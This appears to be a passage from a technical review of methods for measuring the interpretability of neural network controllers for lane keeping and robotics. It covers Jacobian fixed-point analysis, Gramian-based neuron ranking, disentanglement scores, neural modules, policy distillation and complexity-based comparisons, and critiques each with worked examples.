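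4. Compute the Jacobian's eigenvalues. A negative real part means that a small disturbance in the corresponding direction dies away, and a positive one means that it grows.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let each have a time constant of one second and excite the other with a weight of 1.5:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + \tanh(1.5\,x_2 + I), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + \tanh(1.5\,x_1 + I)$$

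When $I$ is zero, a fixed point must satisfy $x_1 = x_2 = s$ with $s = \tanh(1.5\,s)$. There are three solutions: 0, 0.858 and −0.858. The Jacobian at each of them is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1.5\,g \\ 1.5\,g & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = 1 - s^2$$

and its eigenvalues are $-1 + 1.5g$, for changes that the neurons share, and $-1 - 1.5g$, for differences between them. At zero, they are 0.5 and −2.5. Any difference between the neurons vanishes quickly, but shared activity grows, so the pair leaves this point. At 0.858 and −0.858, the eigenvalues are about −0.61 and −1.39, so both points are stable.

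The pair can therefore store one of two values. If a left bend briefly gives it a positive input, its state moves to 0.858 and stays there after the bend has left the image. A right bend can move it to −0.858. An engineer could interpret the circuit as a memory of the last bend's direction, which would be useful if low sun whited out the camera.

Testing the two neurons separately would miss this memory. Without its partner, each neuron loses 63% of its activity in one second, so the isolated-cell tests that Hasani and colleagues ran on LSTMs would classify both as fast-decaying. Correlating the state with steering could also miss the memory, because the state stays at 0.858 on the straight road after the bend, where steering is near zero.

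Slow states can be just as informative, because the Jacobian can reveal a time scale that does not appear in the individual neurons' parameters. If the weight falls from 1.5 to 0.95, only the fixed point at zero remains, with eigenvalues of −0.05 and −1.95. Small shared activity now takes 20 seconds to lose 63% of its value, although each neuron has a time constant of one second.

This analysis can also separate architectural effects that activity curves mix together. In an LRC, the factor $\epsilon$ multiplies a neuron's whole rate of change. As long as $\epsilon$ is positive, it cannot create, remove or move a fixed point, though it can change how the network behaves near one. If an LRC and an LTC store different information, the difference must therefore come from something other than liquid capacitance in the final equation, such as the weights each network learned in training.

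Fixed-point analysis requires the network's equations and weights, and an input that can reasonably be held constant. The second requirement is a problem in driving, because a network that receives a new image every fraction of a second may never come close to any of its fixed points. The fixed points also depend on the input. In the two-neuron example, a constant input above about 0.21 removes the lower stable point, leaving only one. The engineer would have to repeat the analysis for several inputs, such as a straight road, a gentle left bend and a sharp one, and check that the network settles faster than the road changes.

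The method also leaves out the car, although a network and a car together can settle into a steady position or swing from side to side even if the network alone would do neither. Including the car would mean treating its position and heading as part of the state, which is manageable when a few equations describe the observations but much harder when a simulator generates the camera image. The method produces a set of points and directions that someone still has to connect with driving, so it does not rank architectures by itself.

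### Ranking neurons with Jacobians

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, also approximates a network by a linear system, but uses the approximation to rank individual neurons. He takes a feedforward network, collects the activations of all its hidden layers in one vector $h$, and treats that vector as the state of a control system. Near a chosen input, small changes obey

$$\delta h = B\,\delta x, \qquad \delta y = C\,\delta h$$

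Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is the output. The Jacobian $B$ describes how sensitive each hidden neuron is to the input, and $C$ describes how sensitive the output is to each hidden neuron.

Control engineers use matrices called Gramians to measure how easily inputs can excite a system's states and how strongly those states show up in its outputs. In Moon's version, the controllability Gramian is $W_C = BB^\top$ and the observability Gramian is $W_O = C^\top C$. He multiplies them and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$ of the product. The square roots $\sigma_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i}$, known as Hankel singular values, measure how strongly each direction in the hidden state links input to output. Neuron $j$ then has the importance

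$$\text{Imp}(j) = \sum_i \sigma_i^{\alpha}\, v_{i,j}^2$$

with $\alpha$ set to 1 in his examples.

His smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. At an input of 0.5, the four hidden neurons have sensitivities to the input of 0.740, −0.238, 0.464 and 0.073. The output's sensitivities to them are 0, 0, 0.689 and −0.438. The resulting importance scores are 0.191, 0.020, 0.075 and 0.002, so the first neuron of the first layer ranks highest.

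This ranking does not depend on how strongly each neuron is connected to the output. With one input and one output, the product of the Gramians has only one direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, and that direction is $B$ rescaled to length 1. The scores are therefore proportional to the squares of $B$'s entries (0.740, −0.238, 0.464 and 0.073). An added hidden neuron with an input sensitivity of 2 and no connection to the output would rank as the most important in the network, even though removing it would change nothing.

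The zeros in $C$ are also misleading. Moon counts only direct influence on the output, so every neuron before the last hidden layer gets zero observability, even though first-layer neurons affect the output through the second layer. Applying the chain rule to his numbers gives sensitivities of about 0.27 for the first neuron and −0.37 for the second. His method ranks the second neuron far below the first, but a given change in the second neuron's activity has a larger effect on the output.

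The rankings also depend on the input at which they are computed. In a second example, with two inputs and two outputs, Moon moved the input to a region where the activation functions respond weakly. The neurons' controllability fell by a factor of about four to six, the largest Hankel singular value fell from 0.198 to 0.060, and the most important direction shifted toward other neurons. A lane-keeping controller's ranking on a straight road might therefore not hold in a bend, so an engineer would have to compute the ranking for many frames and report how much it changed.

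A neuron's importance also depends on the scale of its activity, which makes it harder to compare architectures. Doubling a neuron's activity and halving its outgoing weights changes its importance, even though the network's behavior and the Hankel singular values stay the same. Rankings of neurons from an LSTM and an LTC could therefore differ because the two networks express their activity on different scales. Farsang and Grosu's correlation avoids this problem because rescaling a neuron's activity doesn't change its correlation with the steering.

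Moon's examples are two small feedforward networks, neither of them a controller, and he presents the method as a starting point and leaves networks with explicit dynamics to future work. A recurrent network needs an additional matrix $A$, which describes how the present state affects the next one. The controllability Gramian then has to satisfy

$$W_C = A\,W_C\,A^\top + BB^\top$$

Moon sets $A$ to zero, which is correct for a feedforward network but would greatly underestimate the controllability of slow neurons in a recurrent one. For a single neuron that keeps a fraction $a$ of its state at each step, the equation gives $W_C = b^2/(1 - a^2)$, where $b$ is its sensitivity to the input. A neuron that keeps 90% of its state has more than five times the controllability it would have at $a = 0$, because it accumulates the effects of many frames. The sum is finite only if disturbances die away,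 so it would be finite at the stable points of the two-neuron example but not at zero, where shared activity grows.

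## Matching single neurons to single behaviours

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, define a controller's interpretability by how closely its individual neurons match individual behaviours. Unlike a ranking of neurons by importance, this definition concerns what each neuron does. In their ideal walking robot, one neuron would follow the phases of the gait and another would respond when the robot slips. They call a network with such neurons disentangled, and a network that spreads each behaviour over many neurons entangled.

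### Where the behaviours come from

The idea of disentanglement comes from research on images. Researchers who generate pictures of simple shapes know the shape, size and position in each picture, and can therefore check whether each number in a network's internal representation changes with only one of these "factors of variation". Driving recordings have no such labels for behaviours, so Wang and colleagues derive the behaviours from the network's own neurons.

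1. Run the trained controller and record the environment state and each neuron's response at every time step. For driving, the state covers speed, heading, position relative to the lane centre, heading error and road curvature.
2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts its response from the state. The tree asks yes-or-no questions about one state variable at a time, such as whether the car is within 0.2 metres of the lane centre.
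3. Treat each path from the root of the tree to a leaf as a behaviour, described by the answers along the way.
4. Train a classifier to work backwards from the neuron's response to the path. The exact state may be unknown on a real robot, but the response is always available.

In Pendulum, one of their tasks, the controller has to swing a rod upright and hold it there. A neuron in their NCP for this task had a tree with five paths. On one path, the rod turns clockwise at more than 0.44 radians per second and is between −1.31 and 1.44 radians from upright. An engineer could call this behaviour "swinging clockwise through the upper half of the circle".

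The trees are deliberately small. A path has at most three questions, and each leaf must cover at least 10% of the recorded time steps. An emergency manoeuvre that takes up 2% of a drive therefore cannot have its own leaf.

### Three scores

The simplest score is the variance of a neuron's response within each behaviour. If a neuron stands for "walking", its response should stay about the same whenever the robot walks. With $z^i$ for the response of neuron $i$, $Z^i$ for a factor that depends on its range, and $P^i_k$ for the $k$-th of its $K^i$ paths, the score for $N$ neurons is

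$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{K^i}\sum_{k}\text{Var}\left[\frac{z^i}{Z^i}\;\Big|\;P^i_k\right]$$

A lower value is better. This score compares each neuron only with its own tree, so it does not show whether several neurons respond to the same behaviour.

The mutual information gap compares the two neurons that best match a behaviour. Mutual information, $I[z;P]$, measures how much a neuron's response reduces the uncertainty about whether the behaviour is happening. The initial uncertainty is the behaviour's entropy, $H[P]$, which is 1 bit if the behaviour happens half the time. The gap is the best-matching neuron's mutual information minus that of the second-best, divided by the entropy.

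In an example drive of ten time steps, the car is slow in a bend for four steps, fast on a straight for four, fast in a bend for one and slow on a straight for one. "In a bend" and "slow" each cover five steps, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. In this example, neuron 1 is active exactly when the car is in a bend, and neuron 2 exactly when it is slow.

Neuron 1 removes all uncertainty about bends, so its mutual information with them is 1 bit. Neuron 2 also carries some information about bends, because four of the five slow steps are in a bend. Knowing its response leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so its mutual information with bends is 0.278 bits. The gap between the two neurons is 1 − 0.278 = 0.722 for bends, and the same for slow driving. Each neuron matches its behaviour perfectly, but the pair scores below 1 because drivers slow down in bends.

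Wang and colleagues add a correction for such overlaps. For each neuron $j$, they find the behaviour it matches best, $P_{k^j}$, and remove the information that the neuron gives about $P_k$ only because the two behaviours are related. With $i^*$ for the neuron that matches $P_k$ best, the corrected gap over all $K$ behaviours is

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{H[P_k]}\Big(I[z^{i^*};P_k] - \max_{j\neq i^*}\big(I[z^j;P_k] - I[z^j;P_k;P_{k^j}]\big)\Big)$$

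The three-variable term is the overlap. In practice, a lower bound, $\max(0,\; I[z^j;P_k] - I[P_k;P_{k^j}])$, replaces the inner bracket. In the example, neuron 2 matches "slow" best. Neuron 2 and "slow" each share 0.278 bits with "in a bend", so the lower bound is 0 and the gap rises to 1.

The correction can also hide real redundancy. Suppose neuron 2 is instead a copy of neuron 1.

| Pair of neurons | Average gap, uncorrected | Average gap, corrected |
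|---|---|---|
| One follows bends, the other slow driving | 0.722 | 1 |
| Both follow bends | 0 | 0.639 |

The uncorrected gap is 0 for the copies, because both neurons carry the same information about each behaviour. In the corrected formula, the copy's best-matching behaviour is the bend, which shares its full 1 bit with itself, so the second-best neuron contributes nothing. The gap becomes 1 for bends and 0.278 for slow driving. As printed, the formula therefore partly rewards the duplication that the gap is supposed to penalise. Because the formula uses a lower bound for the second-best neuron, any resulting error makes the reported gap too high, possibly by different amounts for different architectures.

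The third score, modularity, asks whether each neuron gives information about only one behaviour. With $k^*$ for the behaviour that neuron $i$ matches best, it is

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{k\neq k^*}\big(I[z^i;P_k] - I[z^i;P_k;P_{k^*}]\big)^2}{(K-1)\,I[z^i;P_{k^*}]^2}\right)$$

A neuron that gives no information about any other behaviour scores 1. Because the formula divides by $K-1$, scores cluster near 1 when there are many behaviours. The NCP for driving had eight neurons with about four paths each, or 33 behaviours in all. A neuron that matched two of them equally well after the correction, and matched none of the others, would still score 0.969.

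### Six architectures on three tasks

Wang and colleagues compared a feedforward network, a GRU, an LSTM, an ODE-RNN, a CfC and an NCP. The networks learned Pendulum and HalfCheetah by reinforcement learning, and lane keeping from camera images in VISTA by imitation. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forward. They analysed a layer of four neurons for Pendulum, ten for HalfCheetah and eight for driving. In the NCP, these were the command neurons.

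| Task and score | Feedforward | GRU | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CfC | NCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, variance | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| Pendulum, gap | 0.301 | 0.276 | 0.230 | 0.306 | 0.289 | 0.365 |
| Pendulum, modularity | 0.941 | 0.910 | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.907 | 0.955 |
| Pendulum, paths per neuron | 5.00 | 4.90 | 4.75 | 4.90 | 4.70 | 3.45 |
| HalfCheetah, variance | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
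| HalfCheetah, gap | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.145 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.216 |
| HalfCheetah, modularity | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.979 |
| HalfCheetah, paths per neuron | 5.66 | 5.78 | 5.62 | 6.00 | 5.94 | 3.94 |
| Driving, variance | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| Driving, gap | 0.135 | 0.161 | 0.195 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.390 |
| Driving, modularity | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
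| Driving, paths per neuron | 4.88 | 3.88 | 4.25 | 5.25 | 5.50 | 4.12 |

The NCP has the largest gap in all three tasks, and its gap in driving is twice the LSTM's. The gap is also the score that most closely matches how short the explanations are. Other models do better on some measures. The LSTM has the lowest variance on Pendulum and practically ties with the NCP on HalfCheetah. In driving, the LSTM has the best modularity, followed by the GRU and then the NCP. The GRU has the smallest explanations for driving, with fewer paths per neuron than the NCP and slightly fewer questions per path (1.94 versus 2.00).

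Chance could account for some of the NCP's leads. For Pendulum and HalfCheetah, Wang and colleagues averaged five training runs with different random seeds. The NCP's gap exceeds the next-best gap by about one standard deviation on Pendulum and by less than one on HalfCheetah. Wang and colleagues give no spread for driving, where the NCP's lead is by far the largest.

The results also depend on how the trees are built. Wang and colleagues repeated the Pendulum analysis with different amounts of pruning and different minimum leaf sizes. The NCP kept the largest gap in every setting except the one where each leaf had to cover at least 20% of the time steps. There, the feedforward network's gap was 0.380 and the NCP's was 0.343. The NCP's modularity fell to fourth place in two settings. The paper also gives two values for the GRU's modularity under the default settings, 0.910 and 0.955. If the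 higher one is right, the GRU and the NCP are level on modularity.

On HalfCheetah, the NCP earned an average reward of 5,823 with a standard deviation of 513, while the other networks averaged between 3,473 and 5,195 with much larger standard deviations. A robot that runs steadily repeats the same stride, which may make its neurons easier to match with behaviours whatever the architecture. As in the drone studies, the NCP was also the only network with sparse four-layer wiring, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the wiring from that of the LTC neurons.

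An engineer would also want to combine the descriptions from all the neurons, but these can contradict each other. One neuron's path might imply the car is left of centre while another's implies it is right of centre. Wang and colleagues score each network for such conflicts, with higher scores being worse. In driving, the LSTM had the highest score, 0.45, although it had the best modularity. The NCP had the lowest, 0.11.

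Wang and colleagues also applied their method to 128 neurons of a much larger network that had learned HalfCheetah, a Decision Transformer, which is a controller built on the architecture used for language models. It scored 0.007 for variance and 0.981 for modularity, better than all six small networks on both, although its gap was only 0.167. Surprisingly, this makes it the most interpretable network by two of the three scores, even though they acknowledge that reading the explanations for so many neurons takes much more effort.

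### A gait neuron and a tripping neuron

Wang and colleagues also found that, on HalfCheetah, the activity of the NCP's command neuron 7 rose and fell with the robot's stride. The neuron's tree used the position of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin to separate the stance phase, when a foot is on the ground, from the flight phase. Other branches covered lift-off and touchdown.

They link command neuron 3 to failures. They say one branch of its tree corresponds to tripping because a foot touches down too early, and another to the whole body flipping forward. They suggest that engineers could monitor such neurons to detect failures. To check their interpretation of the branches, they measured the average reward for forward movement over the next four time steps.

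| Time steps | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-touchdown branch | 5.41 | 5.41 | 6.05 | 6.73 |
| All others | 6.24 | 6.23 | 6.03 | 5.81 |
| Forward-flip branch | 7.15 | 6.43 | 5.39 | 5.00 |
| All others | 5.36 | 5.79 | 6.43 | 6.66 |

They explain that an early touchdown slows the robot immediately, while a flip throws it forward and then leaves it in a bad position.

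However, these events seem to have been too common to be failures. The first two rows and the last two rows should give the same overall average in each column. In all four columns, this requires the early-touchdown branch to have been active about 24% of the time and the forward-flip branch about 38%. The neuron cannot be in both branches at once, so a failure detector built on it would have raised false alarms about 62% of the time in a robot that was running well. The branches are more likely to be phases of a normal stride, one in which the foot brakes the body and one in which the body pitches forward.

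The evidence from driving is better because it includes interventions. The trees suggested that three of the NCP's eight command neurons mattered little for lane keeping: neurons 3 and 4 mostly followed the car's speed, and neuron 7 was so weakly related to the state that its tree had no branches. Wang and colleagues removed each of the eight neurons in turn and measured how much of the route the car completed without crashing. Consistent with the trees, the car completed at least 97% of the route without neuron 3, 4 or 7, but 29% or less without any one of the others.

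This experiment also shows that a neuron can have a clear meaning without being useful. A neuron that tracks only speed is highly disentangled, so it would raise a network's score even if removing it did not affect the driving.

### Could people use the explanations?

Wang and colleagues also showed ten participants a camera image and, as an explanation, the conditions derived from the neurons' responses. They asked which of two steering angles, in opposite directions, the network would choose. Participants answered correctly 64.8% of the time with explanations from NCPs and 60.3% with explanations from other networks. They found the explanations helpful in 97% of cases for NCPs and 81% for other networks.

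Wang and colleagues conclude that the explanations are useful because accuracy was above the 50% expected from guessing. But participants could also see the road, which often reveals the direction. A group that saw only the images would have shown how much the explanations added. The difference between the NCP and the other networks is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Wang and colleagues call it a minimal experiment and ask for more thorough studies.

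### What the trees leave out

Each tree takes only the current state as input, a limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The current state doesn't explain the activity of a neuron that stores the direction of the last bend, so its tree would probably fit badly and the method would treat a useful memory as noise. Adding states from the previous few seconds to the inputs might help, but it would make the explanations longer.

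People also choose the state variables in advance. If these variables cover only the car's position, speed and heading and the shape of the road, no tree can describe a network's response to oncoming headlights. The form of the tree's questions also affects how many behaviours are counted. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes neurons in a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. One neuron responded when the craft had touched the ground, and another when it was either high up or moving fast, which the paper interprets as a "high-energy" state. A decision tree needs several paths to represent an "either–or" condition, so the second neuron would count as several behaviours even though one phrase describes it.

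Even with suitable variables, the descriptions may be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested how often the conditions inferred from a neuron's response held in the actual state. On Pendulum, the accuracy was 0.47 for the NCP and between 0.24 and 0.30 for the other networks. The highest accuracy in any task was 0.62, for the GRU in driving. One reason is that a neuron can respond equally strongly in two different situations, which no classifier can then tell apart from that response alone. An engineer who relied on these descriptions while the machine was running would often be wrong about its state.

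### The choice of factors

A more general problem with disentanglement is that nobody can find the right factors from the data alone, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets mix all of them together and still produce the same observations. A representation that separates one set must therefore entangle another. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help.

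Suppose a car's distance to the right of the lane centre, $d$, and the angle by which it points to the right, $\mu$, are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread after rescaling. Now define

$$u = \frac{d + \mu}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{d - \mu}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$u$ and $v$ are also independent and have the same distributions as $d$ and $\mu$, so we cannot tell from a recording which pair is the real one. A neuron that follows $u$ is perfectly disentangled if the factors are $u$ and $v$, but entangled if they are $d$ and $\mu$. For steering, $u$ may well be the better choice. It is large when the car is right of centre and pointing further right, and so needs to turn sharply left, and it is near zero when the car is already heading back.

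Wang and colleagues' list of state variables supplies the missing assumption, so the theorem does not refute their scores, but the scores depend on that list. Their trees can split on $d$ or $\mu$ but not on the sum, so a tree for the neuron that follows $u$ would need several splits to approximate one diagonal boundary. If the list contained $u$ and $v$ instead, one split would be enough. An architecture might therefore rank higher only because its neurons happen to align with the listed variables. Repeating the analysis with several equally reasonable lists would show whether this is the case.

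Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that makes the task possible in practice, and they suggest the order of events in time as a promising source. They also trained more than 12,000 image models with six methods and measured them with six disentanglement scores. The scores broadly agreed, except for modularity. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. If seeds matter as much for controllers, the NCP's large lead in driving would have to hold across several training runs before it could be attributed to the architecture.

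### Modules instead of neurons

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, doubt that the single neuron is the right unit to study. They argue that large networks have too many neurons to explain one by one, and that a neuron rarely means much in isolation. They look instead for modules, which are groups of neurons that do one job together.

They encourage modules to form during training. Each neuron gets a position on a plane, and training adds a penalty for connections that are long or strong:

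$$L = \lambda\sum_{i,j}\log\big((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two neurons, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $d_s$ adjusts how much distance counts relative to strength, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, one strong connection adds a smaller penalty than two connections of half the strength, so the network tends to keep a few strong ones. The neurons with the strongest connections can also swap places with others in their layer to shorten the wiring. Afterwards, an algorithm groups the neurons by their connections and by how their activity correlates.

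Soligo and colleagues studied small feedforward networks that move through grid worlds, avoiding obstacles or finding the right key. The networks formed separate modules for separate axes of movement. To confirm what a module did, the researchers disabled it by setting all its parameters to −50. Disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in the three-dimensional world, and disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95% in the key task. With a weaker penalty, the modules were less clearly specialised. Disabling one reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

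They also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. In the key task, the intact network's up and down moves led to 37 successes for every failure. The ratio fell to 9 successes for every failure with the module disabled, and to 1 success for every 103 failures with its signs reversed. Reversing the signs made the network move the wrong way vertically, which is strong evidence that the module controls vertical movement. Unlike Wang and colleagues' trees, which describe what a neuron responds to, these tests establish what a group of neurons does.

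By the time modules appeared, the success rate had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% in the key task. The networks also ended up with about 90% fewer parameters, so part of the gain in readability may come from their smaller size. In the video game Pong, the sparse network had just one module, but its wiring showed that it relied too heavily on the opponent's position, which was a good guide only because the opponent always followed the ball. The researchers removed that input and retrained the network with little loss in performance.

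The driving NCP may need a similar analysis. Removing any one of five command neurons ruined its driving, so those neurons probably work together. A score that rewards each neuron for having its own behaviour could miss what they do as a group. Soligo and colleagues do not offer an alternative ranking of architectures. They tested only one type of network and say that the field still lacks formal measures of how accurate and how manageable an interpretation is.

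## How hard the policy is to simulate or verify

An engineer may not need to know what a neuron or module stands for, as long as someone can follow the controller's calculation or prove that it never takes a dangerous action. Some definitions therefore call one controller more interpretable than another if it takes less work to follow or check. Kohler and colleagues run the policy on a computer and measure how long it takes to compute one action and how many bytes the policy takes up. They use these measurements as proxies for the two sides of Lipton's simulatability.

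### Distilling a network into a simpler policy

Kohler and colleagues distil networks that already perform well, which they call experts, by training a simpler "student" policy to copy each one.

1. Let the expert control the machine, and record each state and the expert's action.
2. Fit a student to these examples.
3. Let the student take control, and record the states it reaches along with the action the expert would have chosen in each.
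4. Add these to the examples, fit a new student, and repeat.

Stopping after step 2 gives behaviour cloning, which is open-loop training, as with the lane-keeping networks. The full loop, known as DAgger, produced better students, probably because it also trains them on the states they reach through their own mistakes.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, add a weight for how much is at stake in each state:

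$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the reward the expert can expect from state $s$ onward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward it can expect if it first takes action $a$. If the best action leads to a reward of 100 and the worst to 99, the state has a weight of 1. If the worst action leads to a crash and a reward of 20, the weight is 80. The method, VIPER, uses these weights to train decision trees. Its tree needed 769 nodes to play the video game Pong perfectly, while a tree trained with DAgger, which doesn't use the weights, needed 7,967.

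Kohler and colleagues fitted 15 kinds of student: a linear policy, five sizes of decision tree, five sizes of oblique tree and four sizes of small neural network. An oblique tree splits on weighted sums of state variables, so a single split can form a diagonal boundary that an ordinary tree would need several splits to approximate. The 16 tasks included simulated robots and Atari games, with the games' objects listed as numbers instead of pixels. Repeated runs produced about 40,000 policies, about 35,000 of them for simple control tasks.

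### Unfolding a policy for MountainCar

In MountainCar, one of the simple tasks, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill. It has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The state consists of the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$, and the actions are to push left, coast or push right. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy that computes a score for each action and takes the highest:

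$$y_{left} = 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575$$

$$y_{coast} = -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63$$

$$y_{right} = -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054$$

Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at $p = -0.5$, and moving right at 0.03. The scores are −0.834, 0.150 and 0.683, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 1.015, −1.205 and 0.188, so the policy pushes left.

A programmer would normally store this policy in a file and call a library function to get each action, which hides the arithmetic. Kohler and colleagues instead "unfold" it into plain Python that performs every operation in sequence. Computing one action takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons to find the highest score.

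Without unfolding, policies of the same class got almost the same scores even when they had very different numbers of parameters, probably because the fixed time needed to call the library far exceeds the time spent on arithmetic. Such scores would contradict human evaluations, cited by Kohler and colleagues, in which people considered models of the same class but different sizes unequally interpretable. Comparisons between classes can also mislead, since one library may process a whole array at once while another performs its operations one by one.

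### Why the two scores disagree

Decision trees take less computing time than neural networks but can be larger. For example, a balanced tree for MountainCar with 64 leaves contains 63 questions, but choosing an action means answering only six of them. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons needs 14 multiplications, 14 additions and six comparisons for every action, but it can be written out as seven short formulas. The tree is therefore the better choice for working out one action, though the network may be better for someone who has to read the whole policy.

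No single class gave the best trade-off between performance and these scores on every task. A small network was best for landing a simulated spacecraft (LunarLander) under every score, and a tree was best for Pong. In Seaquest, a game whose state has 180 numbers, no student reached the passing score. Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict the interpretability scores from features of the task. The number of state variables accounted for 81% of the feature importance when the model predicted computing time and 36% when it predicted size.

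These results partly reflect the training methods. Kohler and colleagues fitted their trees with a standard algorithm that does not look for the smallest tree that performs well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes this point about VIPER, whose trees are smaller than DAgger's but still not the best available trade-off between size and performance. A better algorithm could therefore improve the trees' scores without changing how easy trees are to read.

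### Machine effort and human effort

Kohler and colleagues argue that their proxies agree with user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models built on equations. The computing times do agree with those studies. But networks sometimes score better than trees on size, and for these cases the paper cites Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to understand than a deep tree. If a result in either direction counts as support, the agreement is weak evidence that the proxies measure what people find easy to understand. The user studies also tested models that classify data, such as proteins, rather than controllers.

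Computers also differ from people in how long they take for each operation, which could change the comparison. Python takes roughly as long to multiply two numbers as to compare them. If a person needs 30 seconds for a multiplication, 10 for an addition and 2 for a comparison, the linear MountainCar policy would take about four minutes per action and the six-question tree 12 seconds, a ratio of 20 to 1. Counting operations gives a ratio of 14 to 6.

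Size in bytes has similar problems. Renaming a variable from "s[0]" to "car_position" makes the program longer but easier to read. The proxies also don't account for patterns that a reader can spot. A reader who experiments with the three MountainCar formulas will find that, apart from coasting near top speed, the policy mostly pushes in the direction the car is already moving. That description is easier to remember than 14 operations, and it explains why the policy works.

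More recent work has not settled how well the proxies match human effort. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extend the method by cutting branches from distilled trees and checking the reward after each cut. On a version of lunar lander with continuous actions, they cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average reward fell from 237 to 206. They measure interpretability by leaf count but say that only user studies can establish whether it matches what people understand.

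*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports a user study in which fifty participants were given a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and were asked to work out the policy's action. The researchers recorded their answers, response times and trust in the tree. The study used only one kind of model, so it cannot show that trees are easier to follow than small networks.

Its inputs were also features from a convolutional network, with names like "Feature 2" and values like 6,909.615. A participant could give four correct answers without learning anything about how the policy plays. (The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree printed in the paper first splits on feature 13, so the participants may have seen a different tree.) The 32 unnamed features of the lane-keeping network would pose the same problem. To test the proxies, researchers would have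 to give people unfolded policies of several classes, with meaningful variable names, and check whether their times and errors correlate with the computer's scores.

### Ranking classes by the difficulty of questions

A theoretical approach avoids timing any particular program. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare whole classes of models by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. Their models take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. Let $Q(C)$ be the problem of answering question $Q$ for models in class $C$. Then $C_1$ is strictly more interpretable than $C_2$ with respect to $Q$ if

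$$Q(C_1) \in K_1, \qquad Q(C_2) \text{ is hard for } K_2, \qquad K_1 \subsetneq K_2$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are complexity classes, which group problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input.

One of their questions is whether changing at most $k$ features can reverse the decision (minimum change required). Another is whether there are $k$ features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the others (minimum sufficient reason).

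Suppose a perceptron, a network without hidden layers, decides whether a car should brake. It assigns 3 points to an obstacle, 2 to speeding and 1 to a wet road, and brakes at 4 points or more. When all three are present, the total is 6. Removing the obstacle lowers it to 3, so the minimum change that reverses the decision is one feature. An obstacle and speeding are enough for braking even on a dry road, since they total 5 points, and no single feature reaches 4, so the minimum sufficient reason has two features. Both can be found by sorting the features by points, which is fast even with thousands of features.

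A network with hidden layers has no such shortcut, because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. With 30 features, there are 142,506 possible five-feature reasons. Checking one of them by brute force requires running the network on all 33,554,432 combinations of the other 25 features.

Barceló and colleagues compare perceptrons and multilayer networks with free binary decision diagrams. These are decision trees whose branches can merge and that test each feature at most once on any path.

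| Question | Perceptrons | Decision diagrams | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Polynomial time | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

A polynomial-time algorithm takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Checking a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem is probably harder still, since even checking a proposed solution can be hard.

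By this definition, perceptrons and decision diagrams are both more interpretable than multilayer networks on these questions. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons, while counting how many ways of filling in the unknown features lead to a "yes" is easier for decision diagrams. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found that multilayer networks are also the hardest class for questions about how much of an input could change without altering the decision.

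Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees, which people consider easy to read. The path a tree follows is always a sufficient reason and is easy to read off, but it may include questions that made no difference to the result. Finding the shortest reason requires looking at the rest of the tree.

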